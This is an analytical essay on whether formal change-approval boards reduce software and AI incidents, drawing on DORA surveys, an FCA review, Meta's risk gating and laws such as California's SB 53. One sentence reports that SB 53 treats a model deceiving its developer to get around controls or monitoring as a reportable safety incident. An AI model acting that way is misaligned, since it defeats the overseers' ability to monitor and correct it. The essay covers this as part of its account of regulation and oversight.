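# Do heavyweight deployment approval processes reduce AI incidents?

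## What is a heavyweight approval process, and what counts as an AI incident?

A heavyweight approval process formally requires someone outside a team, such as a board or a senior manager, to approve the team's changes to a live computer system before they take effect. Many large organisations run their IT this way because someone who did not write a change may notice a danger that its author missed. Developers of advanced AI models face a similar question about who must approve a new model before its release.

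Organisations tend to add approvals after something breaks. DORA, a long-running Google research programme that surveys software teams, lists this habit among the common mistakes in managing change. Its researchers found no evidence that formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes, and they argue that adding approvals after an outage makes matters worse by making releases slower and larger. If this counterintuitive finding carries over to AI models, some of the safeguards that governments and developers are building may help less than their designers hope.

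In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays press reports that the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure told staff to expect "controlled friction" when they changed the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, so it is unclear whether the company added a heavyweight approval or a lighter form of scrutiny.

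### One change, two routes

External approval is approval by people outside the team that built the change. It is the feature of heavyweight approval that DORA's surveys measured. The approver is often a change advisory board, a standing committee that reviews proposed changes to an organisation's live systems. Peer review is approval by another member of the same team, usually while the author is still working on the change.

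A review board and peer review can both satisfy segregation of duties, the rule that no one may approve their own change. Regulators often insist on this rule so that no individual controls a change from start to finish. Review by a second person is enough to meet it, and DORA recommends that teams use peer review to do so. An organisation that says its auditors force it to keep a board may think the rule requires more than it does.

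Brigham Young University's *Change Management*, a guide for staff, uses the example of an upgrade to the database behind a course registration system. The engineer first submits a request with a description that a non-technical reader can follow, a plan for checking that the upgrade worked and a plan for undoing it. In the example, the engineers go back to the old version if errors exceed 5% within ten minutes. If the upgrade carries medium or high risk, the engineer must submit the request by 9 a.m. on the day the review board meets, in the week before the work is due. A change manager checks the paperwork and a service manager approves it. The engineer then presents the upgrade to the board, which has seats for security, networks, operations and several other departments. The board approves the upgrade or asks for modifications, and once it approves, it takes over responsibility for the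 decision.

Other boards are stricter. WashU's *IT Technical Change Management* requires unanimous approval at Washington University in St. Louis, so a single member can halt a change unless an executive director or the chief information officer overrules the board. Both universities let engineers make urgent repairs without waiting for approval, and the board reviews them afterwards or in parallel. The heavyweight process therefore checks planned work but does much less about changes that people make in a hurry while a system is down.

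A process can have a board without being heavyweight. *Change Enablement*, from Metro State, a university in Minnesota, describes a board that may only advise on high-impact changes, while a designated person or group has the authority to approve them. It adds that ITIL 4, an edition of a widely used IT management handbook, encourages organisations to give that authority to peer reviewers or automated tests.

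On the lightweight route, the engineer would split the database upgrade into small pieces and submit each one through the tool the team already uses to write code. Automated tests run on it within minutes. A teammate reads the code, leaves comments, waits for corrections and approves. The tool records who approved what, software puts the piece live, and monitoring raises an alarm if errors climb. *Modern Code Review* studied Google's practice using the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a median at Google of under four hours between submission and acceptance. That figure excludes testing and roll-out, but a weekly board is still slower by days.

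The teammate reads the code itself, while the board reads a description of it that the developer wrote for a broad audience.

### Four measures of delivery

DORA compares teams by a small set of measures that go back to its first study in 2014. Lead time is how long a change takes to go live after an engineer commits it (saves it to the team's shared code). Deployment frequency is how often the team puts changes live. Change failure rate is the share of those changes that cause a failure needing repair or reversal. Restore time is how long it takes to return to normal service after a failure.

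The definitions have changed slightly. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that in 2023 the researchers narrowed restore time to failures caused by a software change, which excludes events such as a data centre outage. This matters for judging approvals because reviewing changes cannot prevent failures that have other causes. In 2024 the researchers added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs.

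Suppose a team runs the payment page of an online shop. Over four weeks it releases 20 changes, one each working day. The median change goes live six hours after its author commits it. Three of the 20 releases fail, so the change failure rate is 15%. The repairs take 20, 40 and 180 minutes, so the mean restore time is 80 minutes. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, the documentation of a free tool that calculates these measures, reproduces change failure rate benchmarks from DORA's 2023 report of 5% for the best group of teams, 15% for a middle group and 64% for the worst.

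Now suppose the same team needs approval from a board that meets on Wednesdays, and everything the board approves goes live together the following Monday. Each change waits between five and twelve days. Suppose the board stops one of the three faulty changes, and the other two go out in different weeks. Each of those two failures takes two hours to repair, because the engineers must work out which of several changes caused it.

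| Measure over four weeks | One release a day, peer review | One release a week, board |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead time | 6 hours | about 8.5 days |
| Deployment frequency | 20 releases | 4 releases |
| Failed releases | 3 | 2 |
| Change failure rate, by release | 15% | 50% |
| Mean restore time | 80 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total time out of order | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The board stopped a faulty change, and failures fell from three to two. But the change failure rate more than tripled, because those failures are divided by only four releases. If the team counts individual changes instead, the rate falls from 15% to about 11% (2 of the 19 that went live). Customers lost the payment page for four hours either way. Different invented numbers would give a different result, but the example shows that the measures can move in opposite directions. The rate also depends heavily on whether "change"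 means one engineer's edit or a whole release. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey divides by deployments.

### How releasing a model differs

A release gate is a decision point where a developer holds a model back unless it meets stated conditions. Staged deployment means giving a change or a model to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without public release.

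An approval step at public release comes too late to prevent problems that arise while a company uses a model internally before then. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, also covers internal use. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, large developers must publish, among other things, how they assess risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The law requires developers to explain how they make these decisions, but not to get external approval for them.

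Harvey holds that DORA's measures suit any technology, including large language models. That is fair for much of an AI company's work. The website, the billing system and the filters around a model are ordinary software, which engineers change in small steps that a teammate can read. The claim fits a new model less well. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading the billions of numbers that training produces, so whoever approves it must rely on tests. The developer also cannot easily split a new model into small releases, since training changes its behaviour everywhere at once.

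AI models also differ from ordinary software in how easily a release can be reversed. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can quickly switch users back to the old version, but that doesn't undo what users have already done with the model's help. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people hold copies and no one can recall them. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed for months, whereas a fault like a broken payment page sets off an alarm in minutes.

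Small samples also make the change failure rate hard to interpret. The hypothetical payment team made 20 releases in a month. If a developer launches four major models in a year and has trouble with one, its change failure rate is 25%, but we can infer almost nothing about its approval process from so few launches.

### What counts as an AI incident

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard. The most serious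 incidents are AI disasters, which disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

That scale ranks events by how bad they are. To judge approvals, it helps to sort them by how they come about as well:

- Outages, in which a service stops working. The cause may lie in the AI system, in code that an AI tool wrote, or in the plain software around a model.
- Faulty model behaviour, in which the service runs normally but the model gives false, harmful or unwanted output, or takes an action that nobody asked for.
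- Misuse, in which the model does what a user wants and the user wants to do harm. Perset and Aranda count this as an incident even when the misuse is unintentional.
- Harm during training or internal use. Their example is a developer that infringes copyright by training on proprietary material, which happens before anyone outside has touched the model.
- Catastrophe, which can grow out of any of the other four. SB 53 draws a line here. By the account in *AISN #63*, an AI safety newsletter, the law is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage.

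SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its list of these differs from the OECD's. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts this as an incident even if nobody is harmed, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard. The developer's report must also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

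The week of the Amazon outages contained four AI-related outages, one, or none, depending on definitions and on whose account one accepts. The OECD runs a public monitor that uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor's machine-written entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), labels the affair an AI incident and blames poor review of AI-generated code. Amazon replies that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company attributes the damage to systems that let one person's error spread too far. Because the monitor relies on news reports, it also misses most of what happens inside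 companies, and the OECD accepts that it probably captures only a subset of events.

### Fewer, milder or shorter

"Reducing incidents" can mean lowering their frequency, severity or duration, and an approval step can affect each of these separately. Rejecting a faulty change lowers frequency. A board that requires a tested rollback plan before approving a change may shorten failures without making them less frequent. But if the board also makes engineers wait for permission to repair a fault, failures last longer, which is why the two universities have an emergency route.

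How much each dimension matters depends on the class of incident. Most of the harm from an outage comes from its duration, so six hours without a checkout is far worse than ten minutes. Private data can leak in seconds, and restoring the service quickly afterwards does little for the victims. With misuse, the developer may close an attacker's account within the hour and still be too late to prevent the harm.

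The effect of an approval process on incident frequency is easiest to study for common incidents, such as outages. A software team can compare its failures before and after it abolishes an approval board. Catastrophes are too rare for that comparison, and one that an approval process prevented would not appear in the data. An approval process could even cause more small outages, by making releases larger, while lowering the chance of a disaster. A survey that covered only failed changes would record the extra outages but miss the lower risk of disaster.

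## What did software delivery research find about external approval?

Most of the evidence against approval boards comes from one group of researchers. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim began surveying software workers together in late 2013, and their project grew into DORA. In 2014, 2018 and 2019 they reported that teams that need external approval deliver software more slowly and that their changes fail no less often. The link with slow delivery is strong and unsurprising. The result on failures is less certain than people who quote it tend to assume, because the surveys measured failures crudely and cannot separate the effect of a board from the organisation's reasons for setting one up.

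### The 2014 survey

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* is based on survey responses from more than 9,200 people in 110 countries. In DevOps, the developers who write software and the operations staff who run it share responsibility for the result. Puppet Labs, a software company, was an early promoter of DevOps.

The researchers combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time into a single score for IT performance and looked for practices that predicted it. Approval by peer review was among the top five predictors. Teams that needed external approval before deploying had lower scores. Looking at each measure separately, the researchers found that external approval had a large negative effect on speed, no effect on restore times and "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Humble gives the same account in Continuous Delivery's blog post *The 2014 State of DevOps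 Report is here* (2014), writing that external approval slowed teams down while doing "almost nothing to improve stability".

The sample was large but may not be representative. The researchers concede that they did not draw it at random, but argue that its diversity makes up for this. In *A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles*, Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) appear to analyse the same responses. They describe posting invitations on DevOps message boards and Twitter and asking participants to refer colleagues. People who follow those forums had probably already heard the case against approval boards.

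The failure result has another weakness. The researchers had meant to include change failure rate in the performance score, but they dropped it because it did not correlate significantly with the other three measures. It did not correlate strongly with any specific practice either, even though automated testing correlated with shorter lead times, and version control (a full record of every version of the code) with faster delivery and repairs. Anyone who concludes from the 2014 data that boards do not prevent failures would have to conclude the same about automated tests, which the researchers recommend. Perhaps respondents' estimates of their failure rates were too rough to reveal the effect of any practice.

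### Four years of surveys in one book

Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, brought together the surveys of 2014 to 2017, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked readers to invite friends and colleagues (snowball sampling).

Respondents answered for the main application or service they worked on. They chose a lead time and a restore time from a list that ran from under an hour to over six months. They also estimated what percentage of changes degraded the service or later needed a repair, such as a patch or a rollback. For many questions about working practices, they rated how far they agreed with a statement. The researchers did not check these answers against system logs.

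The book compares four arrangements: external approval of every change, approval of high-risk changes only, peer review within the team, and no approval process. Teams with peer review or no process performed better, and teams that needed external approval for every change performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance. This last result deserves more attention because the release gate for a new AI model resembles approval of a few high-risk changes much more than approval of every change.

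Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, quotes the book's results for each measure. External approval was associated with longer lead times, less frequent deployments and slower repairs, but had "no correlation with change fail rate". The book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" is about delivery performance as a whole, not failed changes alone.

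The book is not entirely consistent about boards. An early chapter lists having a board among the factors that did not predict performance, while the next chapter reports that boards are negatively correlated with both speed and stability. These findings could both be true, since an organisation may have a board that does not need to approve each release. Stability also includes restore time, so boards could be associated with worse stability but not with more failures. However, the 2014 report had found no effect on restore time, so that result had changed by the time of the book.

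### The 2019 survey

The most often quoted figures come from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. Almost 1,000 people took part in the 2019 survey. The 31,000 professionals mentioned in the report's introduction are the total over six years. About half of the 2019 respondents were in North America, 38% worked in the technology industry and 26% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees.

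The researchers used two constructs to test approvals. A construct is a score for something researchers cannot observe directly, usually calculated from several related answers. One measured heavyweight approval of significant changes, and the other measured whether a team had a clear process. Teams scored well on the second if members knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and felt confident of getting changes through in good time.

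The researchers also sorted respondents into four performance groups with cluster analysis, a statistical method that puts similar sets of answers together. The groups had these typical values:

| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Deployment frequency | several times a day | daily to weekly | weekly to monthly | monthly to twice a year |
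| Lead time | under a day | a day to a week | a week to a month | one to six months |
| Restore time | under an hour | under a day | under a day | a week to a month |
| Change failure rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisations had heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. If half of all respondents worked under heavyweight approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. The difference is large, but five in six respondents under heavyweight approval would still not be low performers.

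Respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. A clear process can still be heavyweight. DORA recommends dropping formal external approval, but adds that an organisation can improve delivery just by explaining its existing process better. The result is partly circular, because people on fast teams have good reason to feel confident that their changes will go through in time.

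The researchers tested the main argument for boards, that formal approval makes releases safer, and found no evidence linking it to lower change failure rates. They report that their data supported a rival hypothesis: more approvals slow the process, so teams release larger batches less often, and those batches fail more often and do more damage.

It isn't clear how directly the 2019 analysis tested the claim about batch size, the amount of change that goes live in one release. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues say they used deployment frequency as a stand-in because batch size is hard to measure in software. The substitution works if a team produces the same amount of change whether or not it has an approval board. But if a board discourages people from proposing changes, releases become rarer without becoming larger. If the 2019 analysis used the same stand-in, it shows that heavyweight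 approval is associated with infrequent releases, but not necessarily with large ones.

DORA's researchers would keep boards to inform teams of each other's changes, help them improve their processes and weigh in on business decisions with a serious trade-off, such as whether to launch sooner at greater risk. In its current guidance on approvals, DORA also warns against treating all changes alike and suggests flagging high-risk changes early so that people can examine them more closely. Releasing a powerful AI model involves high risk and a trade-off between speed and safety, so this advice leaves room for senior people to decide whether to release one.

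### A sentence that seems to favour boards

One sentence in the 2019 report appears to contradict the rest. Citing the 2014 report, DORA writes that earlier research had found heavyweight approvals "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means organisations with heavier approval had lower failure rates, which would support using approval boards.

The authors almost certainly meant the reverse, because the sentence comes straight after the 2.6 figure and claims to expand on it. *Accelerate* has similar wording. It says that external approval was negatively correlated with lead time, which would literally mean that approval speeds up delivery, but then says that approval slows delivery down. The scoring may explain the confusion. In their 2020 paper, Forsgren and colleagues put each measure on a six-point scale on which six is the best performance, so a short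 lead time gets a high score. On that scale, a negative correlation with "lead time" means slower delivery, and a negative correlation with "change failure rate" would mean more failures.

The 2014 report does not support that meaning either. It describes boards as having a negligible effect on reducing failed changes, if anything slightly in their favour. The 2019 sentence therefore misreports its source on both readings. Companies that sell release software have repeated the stronger claim. LaunchDarkly, for example, cites the 2019 report for the claim that heavy change management goes with worse failure rates and "actually increased risk". The 2014 survey does not show this, though someone could try to argue it from the batch-size result.

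### Do boards cause the poor performance?

All these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different organisations at one time and do not follow the same organisation before and after it adopts a board. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues say they did no causal analysis because they lacked the data for it, but they use verbs such as "drives" and "impacts" throughout. They reserve these verbs for hypotheses that they derived from theory before testing, which protects against picking chance patterns out of the data but does not establish which factor influences the other.

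Failures can lead organisations to add approvals, as DORA acknowledges. Organisations with more failures would then be more likely to have approval boards, which could make a useful board look useless. Suppose ten companies see 30% of their changes fail and ten others see 20% fail. The ten with more failures set up boards, which cut their failure rate to 20%. A later survey would find the same rate in both groups and no association with approval, although the boards had cut failures by a third.

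Company size could also make the association between external approval and poor performance misleading. The 2019 researchers found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which they attributed to heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems, where changing one part tends to disturb others. A large company is likely to have both. If the coupling causes most of the poor performance, the company will remain a low performer after it abolishes its approval board.

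Two of the four measures that define a "low performer", lead time and deployment frequency, measure speed. Waiting for a board lengthens lead time by definition, so part of the 2.6 figure merely confirms that approval takes time. The 2020 paper forms its groups from three measures, leaving out failure rate. Its high and low groups differ by more than two points out of six on each measure of speed and by about one point on restore time, so the grouping mostly reflects speed.

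In 2019 the low performers had many more failures than the other groups, so the label reflected more than speed that year. But this pattern did not hold every year. In the 2016 survey, low performers typically reported that 16–30% of their changes failed, while medium performers reported 31–45%. The researchers called this surprising and guessed that the medium group was in the middle of rebuilding old systems.

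Nor does the lack of an association with failures prove that boards have no effect. Chance is a minor concern in the bigger surveys. With 9,200 random responses, a measured correlation would normally fall within about 0.02 of the true one on a scale from −1 to 1, and with 1,000 responses within about 0.06. Poor measurement matters more. If people report their approval process and their failure rate imprecisely, the correlation that researchers observe shrinks towards zero:

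observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of approval answers × reliability of failure answers)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect measurement), and the formula assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as about −0.10, however large the sample.

The survey answers about failure rates were coarse. The reports give these rates in bands, the lowest of which is 0–15%. If respondents chose among those bands, a team whose approval board cut its failure rate from 14% to 7% would have given the same answer before and after. In 2019, the median failure rates of the elite, high and medium groups all fell in that lowest band.

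People may also misjudge their own workplace. Someone who resents the board may remember the delays it caused better than the faults it caught. The 2020 paper reports statistical checks for distortions that arise when the same person answers every question, and its authors conclude that these probably did not affect their results. Such checks can detect a general tendency to give positive or negative answers, but they are less good at detecting a specific belief that many respondents share, such as that boards are a waste of time.

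In his foreword to *Accelerate*, the software developer Martin Fowler admired the research but noted that surveys capture subjective perceptions, and he wondered how well the sample reflected the IT world. He wanted to see other teams confirm the results by different methods.

DORA's researchers say they have seen dramatic improvements in speed and stability within months at organisations where engineers and leaders worked together to remove the change-management bottleneck. They give no figures, and these organisations were adding automated tests and peer review at the same time, so the gains may not have come from dropping the approval board.

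I still count the surveys as evidence against a large benefit. If approval boards commonly stopped most faulty changes in ordinary software, years of surveys should have shown some sign of it, but a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), came closer to what Fowler asked for. In February 2021 it published a review of more than one million changes that a sample of firms deployed in 2019. The review used data on individual changes and the incidents they caused, supplemented by questionnaires and workshops.

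Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. Of the nearly 13,800 incidents, 14% affected customers, or about 80 per firm, which implies a sample of roughly two dozen firms. The review therefore covers many changes but few firms, which limits what it can show about differences between firms' practices.

Failures of this kind are uncommon but can be serious. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) quotes the regulator's finding that changes were a root cause of 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

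Major changes, meaning those with high risk or high impact, caused an incident 3.8% of the time. Firms commonly sent them to a change advisory board (CAB). The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. The regulator wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It also suggested that boards might work more like flight control, coordinating changes without really checking them. The high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the boards are effective, since engineers may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting.

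The 3.8% figure does not show that boards make changes riskier either. Boards see the most dangerous changes, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that participants in the regulator's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and the difficulty of splitting major changes into smaller parts. The regulator's published findings do not compare similar major changes with and without a board's approval, so they cannot show whether boards helped.

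Firms often make emergency changes under time pressure and without the usual checks, yet only 1.5% caused an incident, slightly below the overall rate. If the usual checks prevented many failures, one might expect emergency changes to cause incidents more often. But an urgent repair is often small, and the people making it are watching the system closely. The regulator could not explain the result with confidence. It suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that they may not record a new failure separately because an incident is already open.

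The review supports part of DORA's case. Firms that made "smaller, more frequent releases" had higher success rates, and so did firms that made more use of agile methods, which break projects into short cycles of work. But the firms that released frequently also used cloud computing more and relied less on old technology (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021, *Implementing Technology Change*). Any of these factors could explain the better results, and a good engineering department probably has all of them.

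Firms whose arrangements for overseeing changes had been in place for more than a year also had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer arrangements. The FCA's summary was that changes succeed more often at firms with "strong governance and risk management strategies". Defenders of formal oversight can fairly cite this finding, but the comparison was based on how long the arrangements had existed, and a long-standing process can still be lightweight.

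The regulator also listed heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contribute to failed changes. Simmons & Simmons report that the regulator saw peer review, like manual testing, as prone to human error. Its findings support automation over review by either peers or boards, and provide little evidence on whether reviewers should come from inside or outside the team.

Most firms told the regulator that they were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that these answers probably reflect some response bias, since the regulator's wider findings do not appear to support them. DORA's respondents also described their own organisations, so their answers may be biased too.

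DORA's scale is too coarse to separate the FCA's figures of 1.6% and 3.8%. Both would fall in the lowest band, although one group of changes caused incidents more than twice as often as the other. The definitions differ, since DORA asks about any change that degrades service and needs a repair, while the FCA counted incidents. But a survey with bands that wide would still miss many of the improvements a bank's board could plausibly achieve.

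### Sending everything to the board

*The New Change Management*, from the technology research firm Forrester, reports on a separate survey. Organisations that sent every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no better availability, business results or change failure rates than others. Organisations that had streamlined their process were much more likely to report superior business performance.

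The same research found that effective change management was strongly correlated with services being available more of the time. These results are consistent if coordinating changes and tracking their risks improves availability, and having a board examine every change adds no further benefit. However, the correlation may partly reflect hindsight, because respondents whose systems rarely go down have reason to call their process effective. Forrester also objects to citing *Accelerate* as proof that organisations need no change process, arguing that the book compares only centralised and decentralised approval.

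A later survey from outside DORA supports the finding on speed but adds little evidence on failures. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that firms with highly orthodox approval processes were nine times as likely to have very inefficient change management. The firms with the most effective change management had more automated testing and less rigid, less manual approvals. Inefficiency is a drawback, but an inefficient process may still stop faults.

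### AI tools and the gap since 2019

DORA does not seem to have repeated its test of external approval since 2019. In mid-2026, it still based its guidance on approvals on the 2019 report. So the best-known evidence against approval boards predates the AI tools that now write much of the code teams must review.

DORA's 2024 report found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable delivery. The researchers suspected that AI had made it easy to produce larger changes, which are more likely to fail. In the 2025 report, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with instability. These are again associations from surveys, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in other ways.

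The 2025 result gives managers a reason to want more checks on changes, but it doesn't show who should do the checking. If AI tools let a team produce far more changes, a weekly board will either fall behind or spend less time on each one, and a teammate who reviews code by hand has the same problem. DORA's older advice to keep changes small and test them automatically directly addresses the volume, but nobody has yet shown that teams that follow it avoid the instability that comes with AI.

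## How can an approval step lower or raise the failure rate?

The surveys measured only the net effect of having a board. The failure rate could stay the same because the board has no effect, or because it stops some faulty changes but also makes releases larger. Examining each effect of an approval step separately helps distinguish these cases.

### A gate as a test

An approval step resembles a medical screening test. It sorts proposals into those it lets through and those it stops, and it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a share *p* of proposals is faulty. The gate stops a share *s* of the faulty proposals, which is its detection rate, and a share *f* of the sound ones, which are its false alarms. Then:

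fault rate among approved proposals = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the faulty proposals that slip through, and the denominator is everything the gate approves.

For example, a board might review 1,000 proposals, 40 of them faulty, and stop 50% of the faulty ones and 8% of the sound ones. It would stop 20 faulty proposals and about 77 of the 960 sound ones. Of the 903 it approved, 20 would be faulty, so the fault rate would fall from 4% to about 2.2%. A lottery that rejected one proposal in ten would approve about the same share, but the fault rate would stay at about 4%.

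A board with a high approval rate could nearly halve the fault rate or have no effect on it, so the FCA's figure of over 90% is weak evidence either way. The board lowers the fault rate only if *s* is larger than *f*. If the two are equal, the fault rate stays the same, as it would if the board rejected changes at random. If *f* is larger, the board raises the fault rate, which could happen if it approves changes from confident presenters and holds up those from careful newcomers.

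The board in this example stops almost four sound proposals for every faulty one. If 40% of proposals were faulty, equally skilled reviewers would stop about four faulty proposals for every sound one, which would make their work far more useful.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) measures how many severe faults Meta could catch by holding back its riskiest code changes, as scored by different models. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch 10% of the severe faults on average. On past data, holding back the 10% that a simple statistical model scored as riskiest would have caught 27.9% of them. A language model further trained on Meta's own changes would have caught about 42% by holding back the same share. To catch 84.6%, the simple model had to hold back half of all changes.

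By that standard the imaginary board is very good, since it catches half of the faults while stopping about a tenth of the proposals. Meta's figures are also an upper limit on what its gate prevents, because an engineer whose change scores too high during a restricted period can either revise it or wait until the period ends and release it unchanged.

Few organisations know their detection rate, because a rejected change never goes live and nobody sees whether it would have failed. They can estimate it by planting known faults. Airports do this by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). The fakes also keep screeners alert, which matters because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. If the same holds for code, *s* depends partly on *p*, and a board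 will catch a smaller share of faults when engineers introduce fewer of them.

### Twenty changes in one release

Changes pile up while they wait for approval. Suppose a team releases twenty approved changes together and each has a 2% chance of failing, roughly the rate the imaginary board achieves. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the team had released them one at a time, each release would have had a 2% chance of failing.

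Despite that jump, each change is as likely to be faulty as before, so the expected number of faulty changes is 0.4 either way (20 × 2%). Bundling slightly reduces the expected number of failed releases, from 0.4 to 0.33, because two faults sometimes land in the same release. If large releases do more harm, as DORA argues, the extra harm must have a cause that this calculation leaves out.

Changes released together may fail more often because they can clash with each other. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, and any pair might clash. Releasing the changes one at a time lets each author test against a live system that already contains the earlier changes, and when a clash appears, only one thing has just changed. Clashes can still happen, since all twenty changes end up in the same system. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, observes that tests often miss defects that cause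 trouble only when several events or system states coincide. In one of its cases, a configuration change altered the format of one job's output and broke another job that relied on it.

Diagnosis also gets harder, as it did for the payment team's weekly releases. To find the faulty change among twenty, engineers might remove half of them, check whether the fault persists, and repeat. This takes up to five rounds, or 100 minutes at 20 minutes a round.

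Engineers can avoid searching for the faulty change by reversing the whole release, but this usually removes about nineteen sound changes too, one of which may be a security fix. A team also should not count on a quick reversal. In two cases in *Failures and Fixes*, recovery took hours because engineers had to clear stored data or clean up logs as well as restore the old version, though these cases do not show that the size of the release caused the delay.

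Without the board, the team releases twenty changes one at a time, each with a 4% chance of a fault, and expects 0.8 failures. With the board, which catches half of all faults, the team expects 0.33 failed combined releases. The board therefore reduces total harm only if a failed combined release does less than about 2.4 times the harm of a failed single change. If combined releases take three times as long to repair, customers are worse off with the board.

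A team can release changes separately even if a board approves them together. If the board approves twenty changes on Wednesday and the team then releases them one by one, the team keeps the benefit of screening and avoids most of the problems of a large batch, though each change has still waited for approval.

### Preparation and delay

A board can also change *p*, the share of proposals that are faulty when they arrive. An engineer who has to present a rollback plan may discover while preparing that it doesn't work. If the prospect of review cut faulty proposals from 4% to 3%, the fault rate would fall by a quarter even if the board approved everything, and the board's rejection figures would not reflect the improvement.

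The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. In one of Cymek's laboratory experiments, participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. Those who knew that a second inspector would receive their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for those working alone. Each group had about 20 people, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

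Some evidence from software suggests that the quality of the scrutiny matters. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) looked at releases of the Chrome browser and of Qt, a toolkit for building applications. In one Qt release, parts of the code with two or more changes that reviewers had passed without discussion were 42.3% more likely to have defects later. But in one Chrome release, the parts that people reviewed most often also had the most defects. The most likely reason is that troublesome code gets both more changes and more reviewers. The same problem makes it hard to judge boards from surveys.

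Delaying a change gives faults time to surface, but only if someone is testing or using the change in the meantime. Delay can also move a failure to a better time. Meta restricts risky changes at weekends, when few engineers are available to repair a fault, and around Black Friday, when its services are also unusually busy. An engineer who waits until Monday may release the same fault, but more colleagues will be there to deal with it.

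The same approval queue also delays fixes, and an emergency route speeds up only the ones people recognise as urgent. DORA prefers making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too, so that nobody has to skip the checks under pressure.

### Understanding and attention

DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Even close colleagues find this difficult. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which code reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. Meta once let a central release team decide which changes to hold back during busy periods, but stopped because the team could not keep up with the volume. Experts then listed sensitive parts of the code and froze every change that touched them, which also blocked harmless edits, such as those that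 only altered a comment.

None of this directly compares insiders with outsiders. An outside reviewer may know less about the code but more about what other teams are planning for the same weekend, so they could be worse at catching coding mistakes but better at catching clashes between teams.

Even reviewers who understand the work can stop paying attention. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made this argument about people who approve the actions of AI agents, which are AI tools that carry out tasks in many steps. According to *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he told the technology news site The Register that people who make such decisions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

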